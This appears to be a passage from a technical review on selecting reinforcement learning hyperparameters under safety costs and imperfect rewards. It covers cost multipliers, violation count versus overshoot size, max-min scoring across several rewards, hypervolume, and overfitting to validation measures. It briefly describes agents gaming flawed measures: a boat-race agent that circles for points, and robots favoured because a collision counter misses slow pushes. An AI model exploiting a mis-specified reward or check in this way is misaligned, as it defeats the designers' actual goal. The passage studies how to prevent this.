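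*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* limits lost return instead of requiring success. Its agents adapt to an unfamiliar task by using a record of their earlier attempts, and a multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. To cap the multiplier, the researchers tried a range of fixed values on training tasks and chose the largest value up to which return stayed above 75 per cent of its level without a penalty. For a separate comparison with fixed multipliers, they used the rule mentioned earlier, choosing the fewest violations without a clear loss of return. Both rules state in advance how much return can be given up for safety, while a search for the highest return does not.

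What counts as safest also depends on the measure. If $C$ is an episode's cost and $B$ its budget, the average overshoot is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,C-B)]=\Pr(C>B)\;\mathbb{E}[C-B \mid C>B]$$

so an agent can break the limit less often but by more each time. This happened with the simulated Ant. Switching on the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0 to 18.4 per cent but raised the average overshoot from 1.56 to 2.23. A rule based on the number of violations would keep the multiplier on, and a rule based on their size would switch it off.

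A simpler option is to count every unsafe episode as a return of zero and then choose the configuration with the highest mean. In the invented table, if unsafe episodes earn as much as safe ones, the scores become 45, 59, 71 and 5. This selects C without a minimum return and gives no advantage to a robot that never moves. But a high return can still outweigh violations. A configuration that earns 100 with collisions in a fifth of its episodes would score 80 and beat one that earns 75 with none. The rule also treats a light scrape and a serious crash alike, and it makes sense only when useful episodes have positive returns. In Acrobot, agents lose a point per step, so a score of zero would reward violations.

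### Scoring on more than one reward

When the training reward may be wrong, the most direct remedy is to select agents by a measure closer to the goal. Dierkes and colleagues trained LunarLander agents on a reward with terms for distance, speed and tilt, but ranked hyperparameter configurations by how quickly the craft landed. Landing time is too sparse a signal to train on easily, but it is simple to measure afterwards. They did not check whether ranking by the training reward would have chosen worse agents.

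Often nobody can write down the goal that exactly. A designer might then list several plausible rewards, score each configuration on all of them, and keep the one whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the rewards for the boat race are game points and progress round the course, each rescaled so that a good racer scores 100. A boat that circles the lagoon scores 120 on points but close to 0 on progress, so the rule selects the racer. The rule works only if at least one reward on the list gives the exploit a low score. A very pessimistic reward can also dominate the choice and favour an agent that does little of anything. Work on correlated proxies in 2026 tested a similar idea in training, not in selecting between configurations, so its results do not show how well the selection rule works.

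Some hyperparameter searches score configurations on several rewards, but for a different purpose. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023) tuned an algorithm that produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, using a task in which a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel. They scored each configuration by hypervolume, the size of the region between a fixed poor result and the results its policies achieve. They tried 37 configurations of 15 hyperparameters on three seeds, then retrained the best one on ten other seeds. They report a significant improvement, but they tested only one environment and call the work preliminary.

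They also warn that hypervolume can mislead. With two rewards and a reference point of zero on both, a single policy earning 8 on each has a hypervolume of 64. Three policies earning 10 and 1, 5 and 5, and 1 and 10 have a combined hypervolume of only 35, although they offer more choice. Combining rewards into one number always involves some judgement about how to trade them off. In the ore task the designer wants all three rewards, whereas some rival guesses at a single goal may be wrong.

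### When the held-out measure becomes the target

All these rules replace or supplement the tuning return with a better measure. But selecting on the new measure also favours configurations whose scores are inflated by its errors. This effect, the optimiser's curse, applies to validation suites as well as tuning seeds.

The evidence on how quickly this overfitting happens comes from supervised learning and is mixed. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Kaggle, a site where competitors repeatedly submit models for scoring on a public test set, which found little substantial overfitting. A 2025 study they review, covering 64 datasets, separated two effects. The first was that the final winner scored well partly by luck, which larger validation sets reduced. The second was that Bayesian optimisation adapted to the validation scores as it searched, an effect that grew with the number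 of trials and could persist even with large validation sets. An earlier study of 17 datasets had found no such relation with the length of the search.

The reward-shaping search reused the same 25 validation environments for up to 6,000 candidates, which can make the selected agent look better than it is. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. If an agent's return varies between environments with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average over 25 of them is typically wrong by about $\sigma/5$. The best of 6,000 equally good, independent candidates would then look about $0.74\,\sigma$ better than it is. Real candidates in such a search resemble one another, so the true figure is probably smaller. The search did not use the researchers' 100 test environments, so their reported results avoid this inflation, but it may still have led the search to choose worse agents.

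Drawing new seeds or new simulated environments each round takes little extra compute and limits this kind of error, but it doesn't correct an error that every draw shares. If a collision counter misses slow pushes, choosing the fewest recorded collisions will favour robots that push things slowly, however many environments the search uses. Human ratings and trials on real hardware also miss some problems, and collecting new ones after every round would cost too much.

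A researcher can narrow the field with a measure that takes few resources, then apply a more resource-intensive one only to the finalists. Because the second measure chooses among so few candidates, the search selects only weakly for agents that score well because of its flaws. A researcher can also keep one measure out of the search and check it once, at the end. But if the result is disappointing and the researcher adjusts the search and tries again, that measure becomes part of the selection too.
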